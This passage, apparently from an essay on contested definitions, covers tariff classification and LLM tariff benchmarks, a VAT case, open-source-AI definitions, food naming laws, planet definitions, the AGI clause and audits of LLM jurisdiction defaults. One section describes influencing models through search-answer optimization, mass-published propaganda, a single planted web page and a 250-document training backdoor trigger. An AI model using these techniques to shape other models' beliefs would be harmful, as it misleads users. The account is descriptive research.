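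3. If two or more headings fit, take the most specific one, under Rule 3(a). For mixtures and sets where each heading covers only a part, treat the headings as equally specific and go to Rule 3(b), which looks for the material or component that gives the whole its essential character. If that fails too, Rule 3(c) takes whichever of the remaining headings comes last in numerical order.
4. If no heading fits, use the one for the most similar goods. Officials rarely need this, because so many headings cover "other" articles of some kind.
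5. Classify fitted cases and ordinary packaging with their contents, so that a violin case goes with its violin.
6. Repeat the process for the subheadings, comparing only subheadings at the same level.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a plastic screen protector for phones, which could fall under self-adhesive plastic film (39.19), other plastic film (39.20) or other articles of plastics (39.26). Rule 3(a) favours 39.19 because it describes the product most specifically. *Toy Biz* also included a product called Jumpsie, a battery-powered doll that came with a trampoline. Toy Biz wanted Customs to treat it as a toy set. Barzilay accepted the Customs Service's argument that the doll gave the product its essential character, since a child could still play with the doll without the trampoline, and the trampoline would be worth much less without the doll. For the action figures, however,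 she did not reach Rule 3, because the heading for other toys covers only what the doll heading does not, so no figure could belong to both.

Rule 3(c) is unusual because it chooses between the remaining headings by their number, not by what the goods contain. Suppose a sack contains equal amounts of wheat (heading 10.01) and barley (heading 10.03), and neither gives the mixture its essential character. The sack is classified as barley because 10.03 is the higher number. If the drafters had listed the grains in the opposite order, it would be classified as wheat. Importers can still predict the result, and two officials who reach this step with the same headings left will agree.

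Countries that use the system share its six rules and the first six digits of each code, but each country sets its own remaining digits and duty rates. The United States uses ten digits, so an exporter with the right American code can rely on at most the first six elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues report that customs administrations disagree even on the shared digits, for example over HDMI cables, which fit two international subheadings, and a halter-neck bodysuit, which two headings could cover.

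### How well do language models apply the rules?

Tariff codes are a useful test for language models because an authority has often already decided the answer. Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025), in *ATLAS*, collected 18,731 rulings in which US customs officials had told importers which code to use. They used a language model to turn each ruling into a product description, a code and a chain of reasoning. They kept 200 for the final test and used most of the others to train ATLAS, a specialised version of Meta's Llama 3.3. They also tested leading general-purpose models of September 2025. The last column of the table shows the number of fully correct codes divided by the number with six correct digits.

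| Model | First six digits right | All ten right | Share of six-digit successes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 57.5% | 40% | 70% |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 55.5% | 25% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking | 31% | 13.5% | 44% |

ATLAS's advantage over GPT-5-Thinking is in the American digits. On the international digits, it classified only four more of the 200 products correctly, which could be chance. Training on American rulings seems to have helped ATLAS apply the United States' subdivisions of each group, but it may have added little to a strong general model's ability to apply the General Rules.

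The test may be harder than ordinary customs work, because importers tend to ask for a ruling when they are unsure. It may also be easier in one respect, because the model that wrote the product descriptions worked from the finished rulings and could include the features that decided each case, which a real importer might leave out. Yuvraj and Devarakonda work for Flexify.AI, which offers its own tariff tool.

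HSCodeComp, another benchmark from 2025, uses 632 products from an online marketplace. Its reference codes come from e-commerce specialists rather than customs rulings. Zhang and colleagues report that the best system in the original tests got 46.8 per cent of the ten-digit codes right, compared with 95 per cent for human experts.

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported 64.2 per cent on the same products, but for six digits, so the two scores aren't comparable. Their system takes a model through fixed stages. It extracts the product's material, form and function, retrieves about forty possible headings, and narrows them to ten using the headings' wording alone. It then loads the legal notes, which can rule out a heading that looked strong. Next, it chooses a subheading and quotes the notes that support its choice. The system made 158 errors at the four-digit level, more of them in choosing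 between candidate headings than in finding them. In 102 of the errors, the reference heading reached the late stages but the model ranked another one higher.

Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3.6-plus with extended reasoning turned off. More capable models have appeared since, so neither their score nor ATLAS's is a good guide to the best a model could do in December 2026.

### Mistakes and real disputes

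When a model's code differs from the reference code, the model may have misapplied the rules, the rules may allow more than one answer, or the reference code may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues tried to determine which of these had happened for the 226 products where their system's six-digit code differed from the benchmark's. Another language model judged each case from the text of the rules, and a person with customs training confirmed or overruled its judgment.

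| Finding | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System wrong | 34 | It classified 3D-printer filament by its polymer, although the chapter's rules put filament of that thickness under its form |
| Benchmark's code doubtful | 96 | Running shoes coded as other footwear, although a subheading names sports footwear |
| Experts could disagree | 83 | A washing machine's control board, with precedents both for control panels and for washing-machine parts |
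| Faulty product data | 13 | Woven denim jeans with the code for knitted trousers |

If these judgements are right, real boundary disputes outnumber the system's own mistakes by more than two to one, and much of its apparent failure is due to the benchmark. Counting the doubtful codes and faulty data in the system's favour raises its score from 64.2 to 81.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues give about 85.8 per cent for the same adjustment, but that figure doesn't follow from their own counts.

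The audit probably overstates the system's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked only the answers that the benchmark had marked wrong, so they would have missed any product that the system and the benchmark both got wrong. The human reviewer also started from another model's verdict, which makes it harder to reach a different one. Zhang and colleagues call the findings preliminary and have released only 26 of the cases with the paper. Still, several of the published examples are easy to check against the tariff headings, and the shoe example looks like a plain labelling mistake.

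The filament code is a factual error. For the control board, both codes are admissible until an authority rules, so a model that gives only one makes a definitional error even if its answer matches the benchmark's. A single accuracy score can't distinguish these errors or show whether a model reached the right code for a bad reason. Because of the second problem, Zhang and colleagues make their system quote the notes it relies on.

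### What a ruling settles

Officials and judges also find these cases hard, but they have procedures for reaching a decision and for challenging it. A recent British dispute over marshmallows went through most of these procedures. HMRC billed the wholesaler Innovative Bites £472,928 in VAT for "Mega Marshmallows", which are more than twice the usual height and meant for roasting. Confectionery is taxable, and by law it includes any sweetened prepared food "normally eaten with the fingers".

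A tribunal ruled in 2022 that Mega Marshmallows weren't confectionery in the ordinary sense, since most buyers would roast them, and a higher tribunal upheld this in 2024. In 2025 the Court of Appeal found that the tribunals had made a mistake by not deciding how people normally eat them. Food that people normally eat with their fingers counts as confectionery whatever else is true of it, unless that would produce an absurd result. The court sent the undecided question to a new panel.

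In *Innovative Bites Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026), the First-tier Tribunal took "normally" to mean more than half the time and considered four ways to eat the marshmallow: off the skewer after roasting, with the fingers after roasting and cooling, between two biscuits with chocolate (a s'more), or straight from the bag. It held that eating a s'more doesn't count as eating the marshmallow with the fingers, because the fingers hold the biscuits. By the same logic, someone who eats a burger by hand isn't eating the ketchup with their fingers.

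Nobody had measured how often people did any of this. The panel reasoned that a molten marshmallow is easier to eat off the skewer than by hand, so A is more common than B. It also thought that shoppers who wanted a plain snack would buy ordinary marshmallows, so C is more common than D. If A > B and C > D, then A + C > B + D, so the panel concluded that people don't normally eat Mega Marshmallows with their fingers, and Innovative Bites won.

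Either inequality is open to doubt, but because the panel published its reasons, a critic can see which one to dispute, and the losing side can ask for permission to appeal on a point of law. Published reasons also reveal inconsistencies between cases. In *Toy Biz*, Barzilay pointed out that Customs had classified troll figures as toys and an elf as a doll, and that it wasn't clear how the two decisions could be reconciled.

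HMRC argued that, without figures on how people ate the marshmallows, Innovative Bites had to lose because it carried the burden of proof. The panel replied that a court may rely on the burden of proof only after trying and failing to reach a rational finding on the evidence. Rule 3(c) is likewise a last resort in the tariff. Both tie-breaks guarantee a decision, and they come last because they have nothing to do with the item in dispute.

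These classifications depend on who has the authority to decide and for what purpose, and a ruling has little force outside that purpose. Innovative Bites charges VAT on mini marshmallows it sells as a snack but not on those it sells for baking. US courts had held that G.I. Joe figures were dolls under an older tariff, but Barzilay did not treat those decisions as controlling for a heading with different wording. *Nix v. Hedden* settled what importers owed on tomatoes under the act of 1883. If a pupil doing biology homework asks a chatbot whether a tomato is a fruit, and it answers "no" and cites the Supreme Court, the pupil will get the question wrong even though the case is real and the chatbot reported its result correctly.

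## How do commercial interests and expert communities move a boundary?

Most disputed words never reach a court. A company can try to move a boundary by using a word in its own way until others copy it, or by persuading legislators to reserve the word. Experts can move one by adopting a definition that suits their research.

### Three tests for "open source AI"

Since 1998 the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation, has maintained a definition of open source software that most programmers accept. Under this definition, anyone may use, change and share the program, and the developer must supply the source code, the text that programmers edit. Language models don't fit this definition well, because a model's behaviour depends on parameters set during training, and people can download and run those parameters without knowing what data or methods produced them.

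In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition of open source AI. It requires terms that let anyone use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it and share it. The developer must also supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Volunteers tested existing models against the definition, and the organisation's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists the results. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably pass under different licences.

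Meta calls its Llama models open source, although it restricts who can use them and for what. The licence lets most people download the models, modify them and build products with them, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs Meta's permission, which Meta can refuse. A separate policy lists forbidden uses. The terms for Llama 4, from April 2025, also withhold the licence from companies based in the European Union and people who live there, although they may use products that others build with the model.

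When the new definition came out, a Meta spokesperson told The Verge that there was no single definition of open source AI, and that earlier ones did not cover the complexity of current models. That is a fair point about source code, but it does not justify the user threshold, which has nothing to do with a model's complexity. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a better idea of the company's reasons in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" (2024). Meta doesn't make its money by selling access to models, so it loses little by giving them away. If outside developers improve Llama and build tools around it, Meta also depends less on a competitor's platform.

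The argument over training data is harder to settle. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* predicted objections from companies that release models but don't disclose their training data. Others object that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires too little, because nobody can fully study or reproduce a model without all of its data. The Initiative replies that a hospital can't legally publish patient records, and that requiring all the data would limit open source AI to a tiny niche. It lets developers withhold such data if they describe it in detail. Its documents aren't quite consistent about other data. The definition requires only a list of publicly available data and where to get it, while the FAQ requires developers to share any data they may legally pass on.

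Like Meta, the definition's supporters can benefit from where the boundary is drawn. EleutherAI, a research group that endorsed the definition, made Pythia, one of the five models that passed, though this doesn't make the definition wrong.

The European Union's AI Act sets a third boundary, which has legal consequences. Developers of general-purpose models must normally write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The Act exempts them if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, its architecture and information on its use. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the licence must allow people to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission's guidelines also rule out monetisation, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose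 AI models*, and deny the exemption to models that pose a systemic risk.

Llama fails the EU exemption's licence condition because of the user threshold. Mixtral does better under the exemption than under the Open Source Initiative's definition. Its French developer, Mistral, released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence, but did not describe its training data in the detail the Open Source Initiative wants. The EU exemption doesn't require such a description, although exempt developers must still publish a summary of their training data.

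| | Open Source Initiative | Meta | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits | OLMo, Pythia, T5 | Llama | OLMo; probably Mixtral, if it meets the condition on monetisation |
| Leaves out | Llama 2, Mixtral, Grok | No written test to apply | Llama; any model with systemic risk |
| What the party gains | Authority over the term, and the same rights for users of every system that carries it | Goodwill and outside developers, while keeping control over its largest competitors | Less paperwork for open projects, with full duties for the most capable models |
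| Late 2026 | Still at version 1.0 | Llama models remain under Meta's own licences | Duties apply to new models since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

Nobody can make these parties agree. The Open Source Initiative doesn't own a trademark on "open source", so it can't stop Meta from using the term. It also refuses to certify individual AI systems, and describes its list of which systems pass or fail as a learning exercise. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* argues that somebody will have to check whole systems and not only their licences. Until then, a user who asks whether a new model is open source will often rely on the developer's description.

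By the test in the second section, whether Llama is open source depends on the definition. But if a European company asks because it wants the exemption, Meta's use of the term doesn't apply, and a yes from a model could cost the company a lot of money.

### Milk, burgers and diamonds

Makers of plant-based food want to use familiar names, and livestock and dairy farmers want to keep those names for themselves. A German association against unfair competition sued TofuTown, a German company, for selling products called "Soyatoo Tofu butter" and "Veggie Cheese". TofuTown argued that shoppers now understood such names differently, and that it always added a word for the plant. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-422/16* (2017) rejected both arguments. EU law reserves "milk" for animal milk and "butter" and "cheese" for products made from it, whatever other words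 are on the label. Coconut milk and peanut butter are exceptions, as the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn notes, but soya and tofu products are not.

The court reasoned that a descriptive word can't completely rule out confusion. Hardly any label could meet that standard, and it doesn't explain why shoppers are trusted to understand the name "peanut butter". A spokesman for the European Vegetarian Union told Verdict that the ruling had little to do with consumer protection. Dairy producers argued more simply that the words belonged to them, and that explaining the difference on the packet did not entitle anyone else to use them.

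The outcome for "steak" was the opposite. France banned names such as "steak" and "sausage" for products made from plant protein, even with "soya" in front. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-438/23* (2024), the same court held that a country can't impose a general ban like this unless it has first adopted a legal name, meaning a name that the law assigns to a food that meets set conditions. No such name existed for steak. French authorities could still prosecute a seller whose packaging misled people. Soya steak and soya cheese therefore had different legal positions because legislators had dealt with the word "cheese" but not "steak".

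Meat producers turned to legislators. The European Parliament rejected a ban on meat names in October 2020, as The Nomad Today reported, but supported one in October 2025 that covered burgers and sausages. The separate vote on food names in 2025 was 355 to 247. Fortune's *‘Let’s trust consumers and stop this hot dog populism’* (2025) gave the result as 532 to 78, but the European Parliament's *Strengthening of the position of farmers in the food supply chain* (2025) gives those figures for a whole package of amendments, much of it about farmers' contracts.

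The final law is narrower. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 560 votes to 75, again as part of the wider package, and national governments adopted it later that month. According to Parliament's summary of the adopted text (2026), under the same title, the law defines meat as the edible parts of animals and reserves about thirty other words, including "steak", "bacon" and "chicken". It doesn't reserve "burger" or "sausage". Meat grown from animal cells in a factory can't be sold under the reserved words, so something a biologist would identify as chicken muscle won't legally be chicken. The rules on names take effect after a three-year transition, according to Agriland's *EU rules supporting farmers' position in food supply chain adopted*. EU law therefore still permits "vegan bacon" in December 2026, although many headlines from June describe it as banned.

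Céline Imart, the French politician and cereal farmer who sponsored the ban, called it a victory for producers and for the clarity consumers deserve. News Times' *EU to ban plant-based ‘steaks’ and ‘bacon’* (2026) reports that livestock farmers feared that shoppers would be misled and that their own sector would be harmed. Only the first fear is about what words mean to people. In the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Netherlands objected that the restrictions add nothing to consumer clarity and discourage investment in new products. Germany thought the rules unnecessary and abstained, but it welcomed the exclusion of "burger", "sausage" and "schnitzel" from the ban, since German shops use those words for many products other than meat.

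Proposals in August 2026 would add "burger", "sausage", "nugget" and "meatball" to the EU naming ban, according to *Terms including 'burger' and 'sausage' could be added to EU naming ban* (Bambridge-Sutton, 2026). They would also require meat products to contain only meat, apart from substances needed to make them. A burger that is half beef and half mushroom would then also lose the name, which is hard to defend as protecting people who want beef. Parliament's agriculture committee was due to vote in December.

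In July 2018 the US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive advertising, changed its definition of a diamond in favour of laboratory-grown stones. Its guides for the jewellery trade had defined a diamond as a natural mineral made essentially of pure carbon in a particular crystal form. The commission deleted the word "natural". It reasoned that laboratories can now grow stones with essentially the same optical, physical and chemical properties as mined ones, so those stones are diamonds.

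Companies that grow diamonds had a strong case for using the word, because a jeweller usually needs special equipment to tell grown diamonds from mined ones. Mining companies argue that buyers pay for more than a crystal, and many buyers do care about a stone's age, rarity and natural origin. The commission partly accommodated this argument by expecting sellers of grown stones to add a phrase such as "laboratory-grown". That phrase makes "diamond" acceptable for grown stones in the United States, while the EU does not accept "tofu butter" whatever words are added. ISO 18323, the diamond trade's own international standard from 2015, still reserves "diamond" on its own for natural stones.

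### Planets for astronomers and for geologists

Experts with no product to sell also need different boundaries. In 2006, members of the International Astronomical Union (IAU) voted that a planet in the solar system must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto meets the first two conditions but shares its region with many other icy bodies, so the IAU made it a dwarf planet and the number of planets fell to eight.

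There is a good argument for the third condition, although it sounds arbitrary. In "What Is a Planet?" (2006), the astronomer Steven Soter divided the mass of each body by the total mass of everything else in its orbital zone. Mars has the lowest score of the eight planets, at roughly 5,100. Ceres, the largest asteroid, scores 0.33 and Pluto about 0.08. No known body in the solar system falls near the middle of this gap. For astronomers who study how planets form, the gap separates the bodies that came to dominate their orbits from the material left over.

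Planetary geologists study surfaces and interiors, so the gap is of little use to them. Pluto has mountains of water ice and glaciers of nitrogen, and a geologist would explain them the same way wherever Pluto orbited. "A Geophysical Planet Definition" (Kirby Runyon and colleagues, 2017) defines a planet as any body that is massive enough to be round but has never been massive enough for nuclear fusion, which powers stars. This gives the solar system about 110 planets, including the Moon. "Moons Are Planets" (Philip Metzger and colleagues, 2022) defends a similar view, arguing that scientists called moons planets for centuries after Galileo and that a scientific category should group things by what helps to explain them.

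The astronomers reply that a definition with 110 planets no longer picks out the bodies that shaped the solar system. Each side's definition suits its own work, and the two sides mostly agree about Pluto itself (see the earlier discussion of Chalmers). But the IAU's vote changed textbooks around the world, while the geologists' usage appears mainly in technical papers, so anyone who learns the word from ordinary text will learn the astronomers' boundary.

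### Cooperating without a shared definition

Astronomers and geologists still plan missions together and use the same data. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer explained how such cooperation is possible in "Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects" (1989). They studied the early decades of a zoology museum at Berkeley, California. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence of how environments affect evolution. Annie Alexander, who paid for much of the work, wanted to preserve a record of California's disappearing wildlife. Amateur collectors shared her love of nature, while trappers mostly wanted money for animals.

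Grinnell gave people standard forms and instructions, so that each specimen arrived with the date, the place and other details. He did not try to convert the trappers to his theory. They could fill in the form without caring about evolution, and he could use it whatever their reasons for going out. Star and Griesemer called such things boundary objects. They are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, and stable enough for all the groups to recognise them as the same thing. The "boundary" in the term is between groups of people, not between what a word includes and excludes.

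They described four types:

- A repository, such as the museum's collection, stores items so that each group can take out what it needs.
- An ideal type, such as a species diagram, leaves out local detail and can be adapted to particular cases.
- Objects with coincident boundaries have the same outline but different contents. Everyone worked with the map of California, but the collectors' maps showed roads and campsites, and the biologists' maps showed zones of plant and animal life.
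- A standardised form, such as Grinnell's, makes information comparable when people collect it far apart.

"Pluto" works in much the same way. Researchers can use images that an archive files under that name whether or not they call Pluto a planet. They run into trouble only when they need to count planets. A database that combines two teams' lists of planets can easily count the Moon as a planet but leave out Titan, Saturn's largest moon.

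People who cooperate well without a common definition have little reason to write their own definitions down, so those definitions seldom appear in the papers a model is trained on. This kind of cooperation also works only while people can leave the exact boundary open, which they can't do if a payment depends on it. The work at Grinnell's museum was not a strong test of that limit.

### When a contract depends on "AGI"

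Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's, but researchers disagree about what to measure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares several definitions. Google DeepMind grades systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. A group of 33 authors uses a theory from human intelligence testing and asks whether a system matches the versatility of a well-educated adult. The researcher François Chollet ignores performance on familiar tasks and measures how efficiently a system learns new ones. A model could improve quickly by DeepMind's measure and hardly at all by Chollet's.

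Aguilera Briones then used each family of definitions to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim held only under the definitions based on performance. Under economic definitions, which depend on whether AI can replace human labour, it couldn't be judged without evidence about jobs. One person chose and scored all the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may well be out of date, but the disagreement between the definitions doesn't depend on them.

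OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft attached a great deal of money to the definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the companies' original agreement limited Microsoft's rights once OpenAI had reached it. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. Willison, a software developer who has traced the history of the clause on his weblog, describes reports that the companies had defined AGI financially, as systems capable of producing about $100 billion in profit for investors. A narrow but very profitable system could pass that test, while a highly capable one that OpenAI gave away would fail.

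In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft kept the term "AGI" in their agreement but changed who would decide whether it had been reached. OpenAI announced that under those terms Microsoft had exclusive rights until AGI, and an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration that it had arrived. Microsoft also received a 27 per cent stake in OpenAI, worth around $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025). A panel is a sensible answer to the conflict of interest, but it would still have had to choose among definitions that don't measure the same thing, with billions of dollars depending on the result.

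The companies did not rely on the panel for long. On 27 April 2026, they announced new terms under which OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, and, as Microsoft puts it, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reports that Microsoft has also given up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models. A date and a cap are much easier to check than whether AGI has been reached. A chatbot that tells users in December 2026 that an AGI declaration would end these payments is making a factual error, because those terms no longer apply.

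### How an interested definition reaches a model

The two main ways for a company to get models to adopt its definition are to put it into the text that future models learn from, or into pages that search systems retrieve when a user asks a question. Meta used the phrase "open source" in announcements and journalists repeated it, so Meta never needed to plan either one.

Researchers have tested the retrieval route more than the training route. In "GEO: Generative Engine Optimization" (2024), Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues showed that adding quotations, statistics and citations to a page could raise its prominence in AI-written search answers by up to 40 per cent, while stuffing it with keywords did not help. They measured how much of an answer drew on a page, not whether the answer adopted the page's view. In "Generative Engine Optimization: How to Dominate AI Search" (2025), Mahe Chen and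 colleagues found that AI search tools strongly favour independent coverage over companies' own websites. If so, getting reporters to use a company's definition works better than having the company publish it many times itself.

The evidence is mixed on whether sheer volume of published text can change chatbots' answers. A pro-Russian network of sites called Pravda published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently with few human readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. "LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?" (Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, 2025) later tested four chatbots and found false claims in only about 5 per cent of answers. The chatbots referred to the network mostly on questions so narrow that better sources hardly existed. The two tests used different questions,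 and NewsGuard's included some written to draw out false claims, so the lower figure is probably closer to what ordinary users would see.

The BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed in February 2026 that a single web page can fill such a gap. He published a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, a subject nobody else had written about. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI search were repeating the ranking.

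In the best-known result on training, Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) found that 250 planted documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The phrase was rare, and nothing else in the training data contradicted its planted use. A company trying to change the meaning of "milk" would be competing with millions of ordinary uses, so the figure of 250 is little help in estimating how many documents it would need.

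These findings suggest that a commercial definition spreads most easily when the term is new and the company is its main source. No published experiment seems to have planted a competing definition, rather than a false claim or a trigger, and measured whether models adopted it. This would be worth testing because the usual defences might not work. A filter can reject a false claim by comparing it with reliable sources, but a company that calls its model open source and explains what it means by that hasn't published anything false.

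## Which definition does a model use when the question names none?

Many questions don't specify which definition of a word they mean. A language model that answers such a question directly has to use some definition, and that is its default definition. Developers rarely choose it deliberately, and the answer often doesn't mention it. Researchers can find it by asking such a question and checking which definition the answer fits.

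Law is a good subject for such tests because what counts as income, overtime or a disability depends on the jurisdiction, meaning the country, state or other body whose rules apply. A question about unemployment insurance that names no country therefore leaves open who counts as unemployed.

### Guessing the country from the language

For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested seven models on 60 prompts about taxes, work, health care, courts and other public matters. Each prompt was a short phrase that named no country, law or agency, such as "Tax filing and payment procedures". A bilingual researcher wrote every prompt in English and Chinese. Four of the models came from American developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B).

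Wang and Suresh gave each prompt to each model under three conditions, which differed in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places ahead of the user's message. They added no instruction in the first, told the model to be a helpful assistant and answer directly and concisely in the second, and told it to give only its single best answer in the third. One bilingual reader labelled all 2,520 answers by hand. An answer that mentioned the IRS, the US tax agency, counted as American even if it never named the United States. An answer counted as "multiple" if it described the rules of two or more countries without settling on one, and as "generic" if it kept to general principles. A second reader relabelled 150 answers and agreed with the first on 125.

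The table combines all seven models, so each column covers 420 answers.

| Country whose rules the answer used | English, no added prompt | Chinese, no added prompt | English, one answer only | Chinese, one answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.6% | 1.0% | 74.5% | 2.4% |
| China | 3.6% | 51.0% | 0.7% | 53.3% |
| Another single country or region | 1.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 1.0% |
| Multiple | 46.2% | 12.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
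| Generic | 25.5% | 35.5% | 8.3% | 42.9% |

With no added prompt, nearly half of the answers to questions in English compared countries, and only about a quarter used American rules alone. Answers to questions in Chinese used Chinese rules about half the time. Adding the instruction to be helpful and concise changed these two shares only slightly.

The instruction to give one answer tripled the share of American answers in English but hardly changed the share of Chinese answers in Chinese. Most of the comparisons in English became American answers, while those in Chinese mostly gave way to general principles. Among the Chinese developers' models, the share of answers in Chinese based on Chinese rules fell from 62 to 46 per cent. So asking for one answer doesn't always make a model choose a country. But a company that wants short replies might well add such an instruction to its chatbot without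 realising that, in English, it turns most comparisons into answers based on American law.

The language of a question is a fair clue to which country it's about. Most people who write in Chinese live in mainland China, so a model that guesses China will usually be right. Guessing the US for a question in English is less reliable, because people also use English to ask about the law in Britain, India, Nigeria and many other places. In both languages, the guess is wrong for the people who most need help with unfamiliar rules. A student in Toronto who asks about unemployment insurance in Chinese may get a fluent account of China's scheme, which doesn't cover anyone in Canada. English speakers in Canada have a similar problem. Wang and Suresh cite a report from the 2026 tax season about Canadian accountants who had to correct AI advice based on US tax rules.

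The figures don't show how many of these answers were definitional errors, because an answer counts as American whether it begins "In the United States" or describes American rules without saying so. A Canadian reader can see that the first kind of answer is about another country, but the second kind may mislead them.

Wang and Suresh suggest several possible causes. English web text comes disproportionately from the United States, so a phrase such as "income tax" often appears near the names of American agencies and laws. Chinese terms for public institutions probably appear mostly near the names of mainland institutions. Human ratings could strengthen the American default if most raters are American. Companies that offer models online may also add instructions that adapt answers to a region, which outside testers can't see.

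The audit can't separate these causes, but it is evidence against models simply favouring their developers' own country. When they had to give one answer in English, the Chinese models used American rules 81 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the American models.

The audit also doesn't fully separate language from wording, as Wang and Suresh acknowledge. The English prompts use American spelling ("labor protections") and refer to "labor unions", which a British writer would call trade unions. The Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. The Chinese prompt on administrative appeals includes *xingzheng fuyi*, the name of a procedure under a mainland statute. A human expert might guess the same countries from these cues. Repeating the test with British spelling and traditional characters would be easy and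 would show how much of the effect remains.

The prompts were also only noun phrases, while people usually write more and may mention a city, a currency or an employer that reveals the country. Several of the models were small or were their developers' cheaper versions. The results are good evidence that language affects the default, but a poor estimate of how often users get the wrong country's law.

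### Matching each rule to its country

A comparison of laws helps the reader only if the model matches each rule to the right jurisdiction. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CrossLex* with 6,149 questions on 55 legal issues under the laws of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract's validity may depend on whether a guardian ratifies it. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it. In Germany, the contract may need a legal representative's consent beforehand or approval afterwards.

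The evaluation has three tasks. In the first, the question names one jurisdiction and the model has to choose the correct conclusion. In the second, each option gives conclusions for all three jurisdictions, and the model has to choose the correct set. In the third, the model has to assign each jurisdiction a conclusion from a pool. The last column of the table counts only answers in which all three assignments were right.

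| Model | One jurisdiction | Correct set | All three matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% |

The way Yang and colleagues built the test partly explains the near-perfect scores in the first two columns. They kept a question only if three other models agreed on its answer and on the law behind it, which removed many hard cases. Legally trained reviewers then checked the remaining questions. The second task is also easier than it looks, because a model can reject a whole set as soon as it finds one wrong conclusion, a shortcut the third task doesn't allow.

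Yang and colleagues conclude that models often recognise the right conclusions but connect them to the wrong legal systems. This seems correct for Llama 3.3, which matched California's conclusion in 78 per cent of the questions, Germany's in 66 per cent and China's in only 42 per cent. One would expect these differences from a model that confuses some jurisdictions more than others.

The scores for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are harder to believe. GPT-5.6 got each jurisdiction right about half the time and all three right 44 per cent of the time. If those figures cover the same questions, it got all three wrong in at least two-fifths of them. A model that had only swapped China and Germany would still have got California right. GPT-5.6 had answered almost every single-jurisdiction question correctly, so failing on all three this often looks more like trouble with the format than confusion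 about the law. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the models that had to agree on every question, so it would be strange if their successors found the law so difficult.

Claude Opus 4.8 gives a better idea of what a strong 2026 model can do. It still attributed at least one real definition to the wrong body in about 13 per cent of the questions, even though every question named its jurisdictions. Naming a country seems to solve most of the problem when the user needs only that country's law, but it is less reliable when an answer has to distinguish between several legal systems.

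### Different models have different defaults

A user who switches to another chatbot may also get a different definition. Across the three instructions in the audit, GPT-5.4 used American rules in 25 per cent of its English answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 54 per cent. Wang and Suresh report that all seven models used Chinese rules more often in Chinese than in English, though some only slightly. Each model's difference can be calculated from the averages they give with one model left out at a time. When the American developers' models had to give one answer, one used Chinese rules for just one more of the 60 prompts in Chinese than in English, and another for 51 more.

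Social media companies, governments and researchers define "hate speech" differently. They disagree about veiled insults, attacks on individuals and which groups to list. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 20 definitions and broke them into 14 elements. Four of these form a basic definition of hate speech as communication with malevolent intent toward a person or group because of characteristics that the group's members share or that others attribute to them. Four more spell out parts of that definition, for example by listing characteristics such as race and religion. The other six add details such as exceptions, implicit hate speech, examples and possible harm to individuals or society.

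Melis and colleagues then combined the elements into new definitions, keeping the wording of each element the same, and asked three models whether posts were hate speech. They used three collections of 3,901 posts each. One collection, HateCheck, consists of artificial posts that test for particular kinds of mistake. The table shows macro-F1 scores on HateCheck, from 0 to 100. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well a model identifies hateful and harmless posts.

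| Model | No definition | HateCheck's own definition | Best definition built from the elements |
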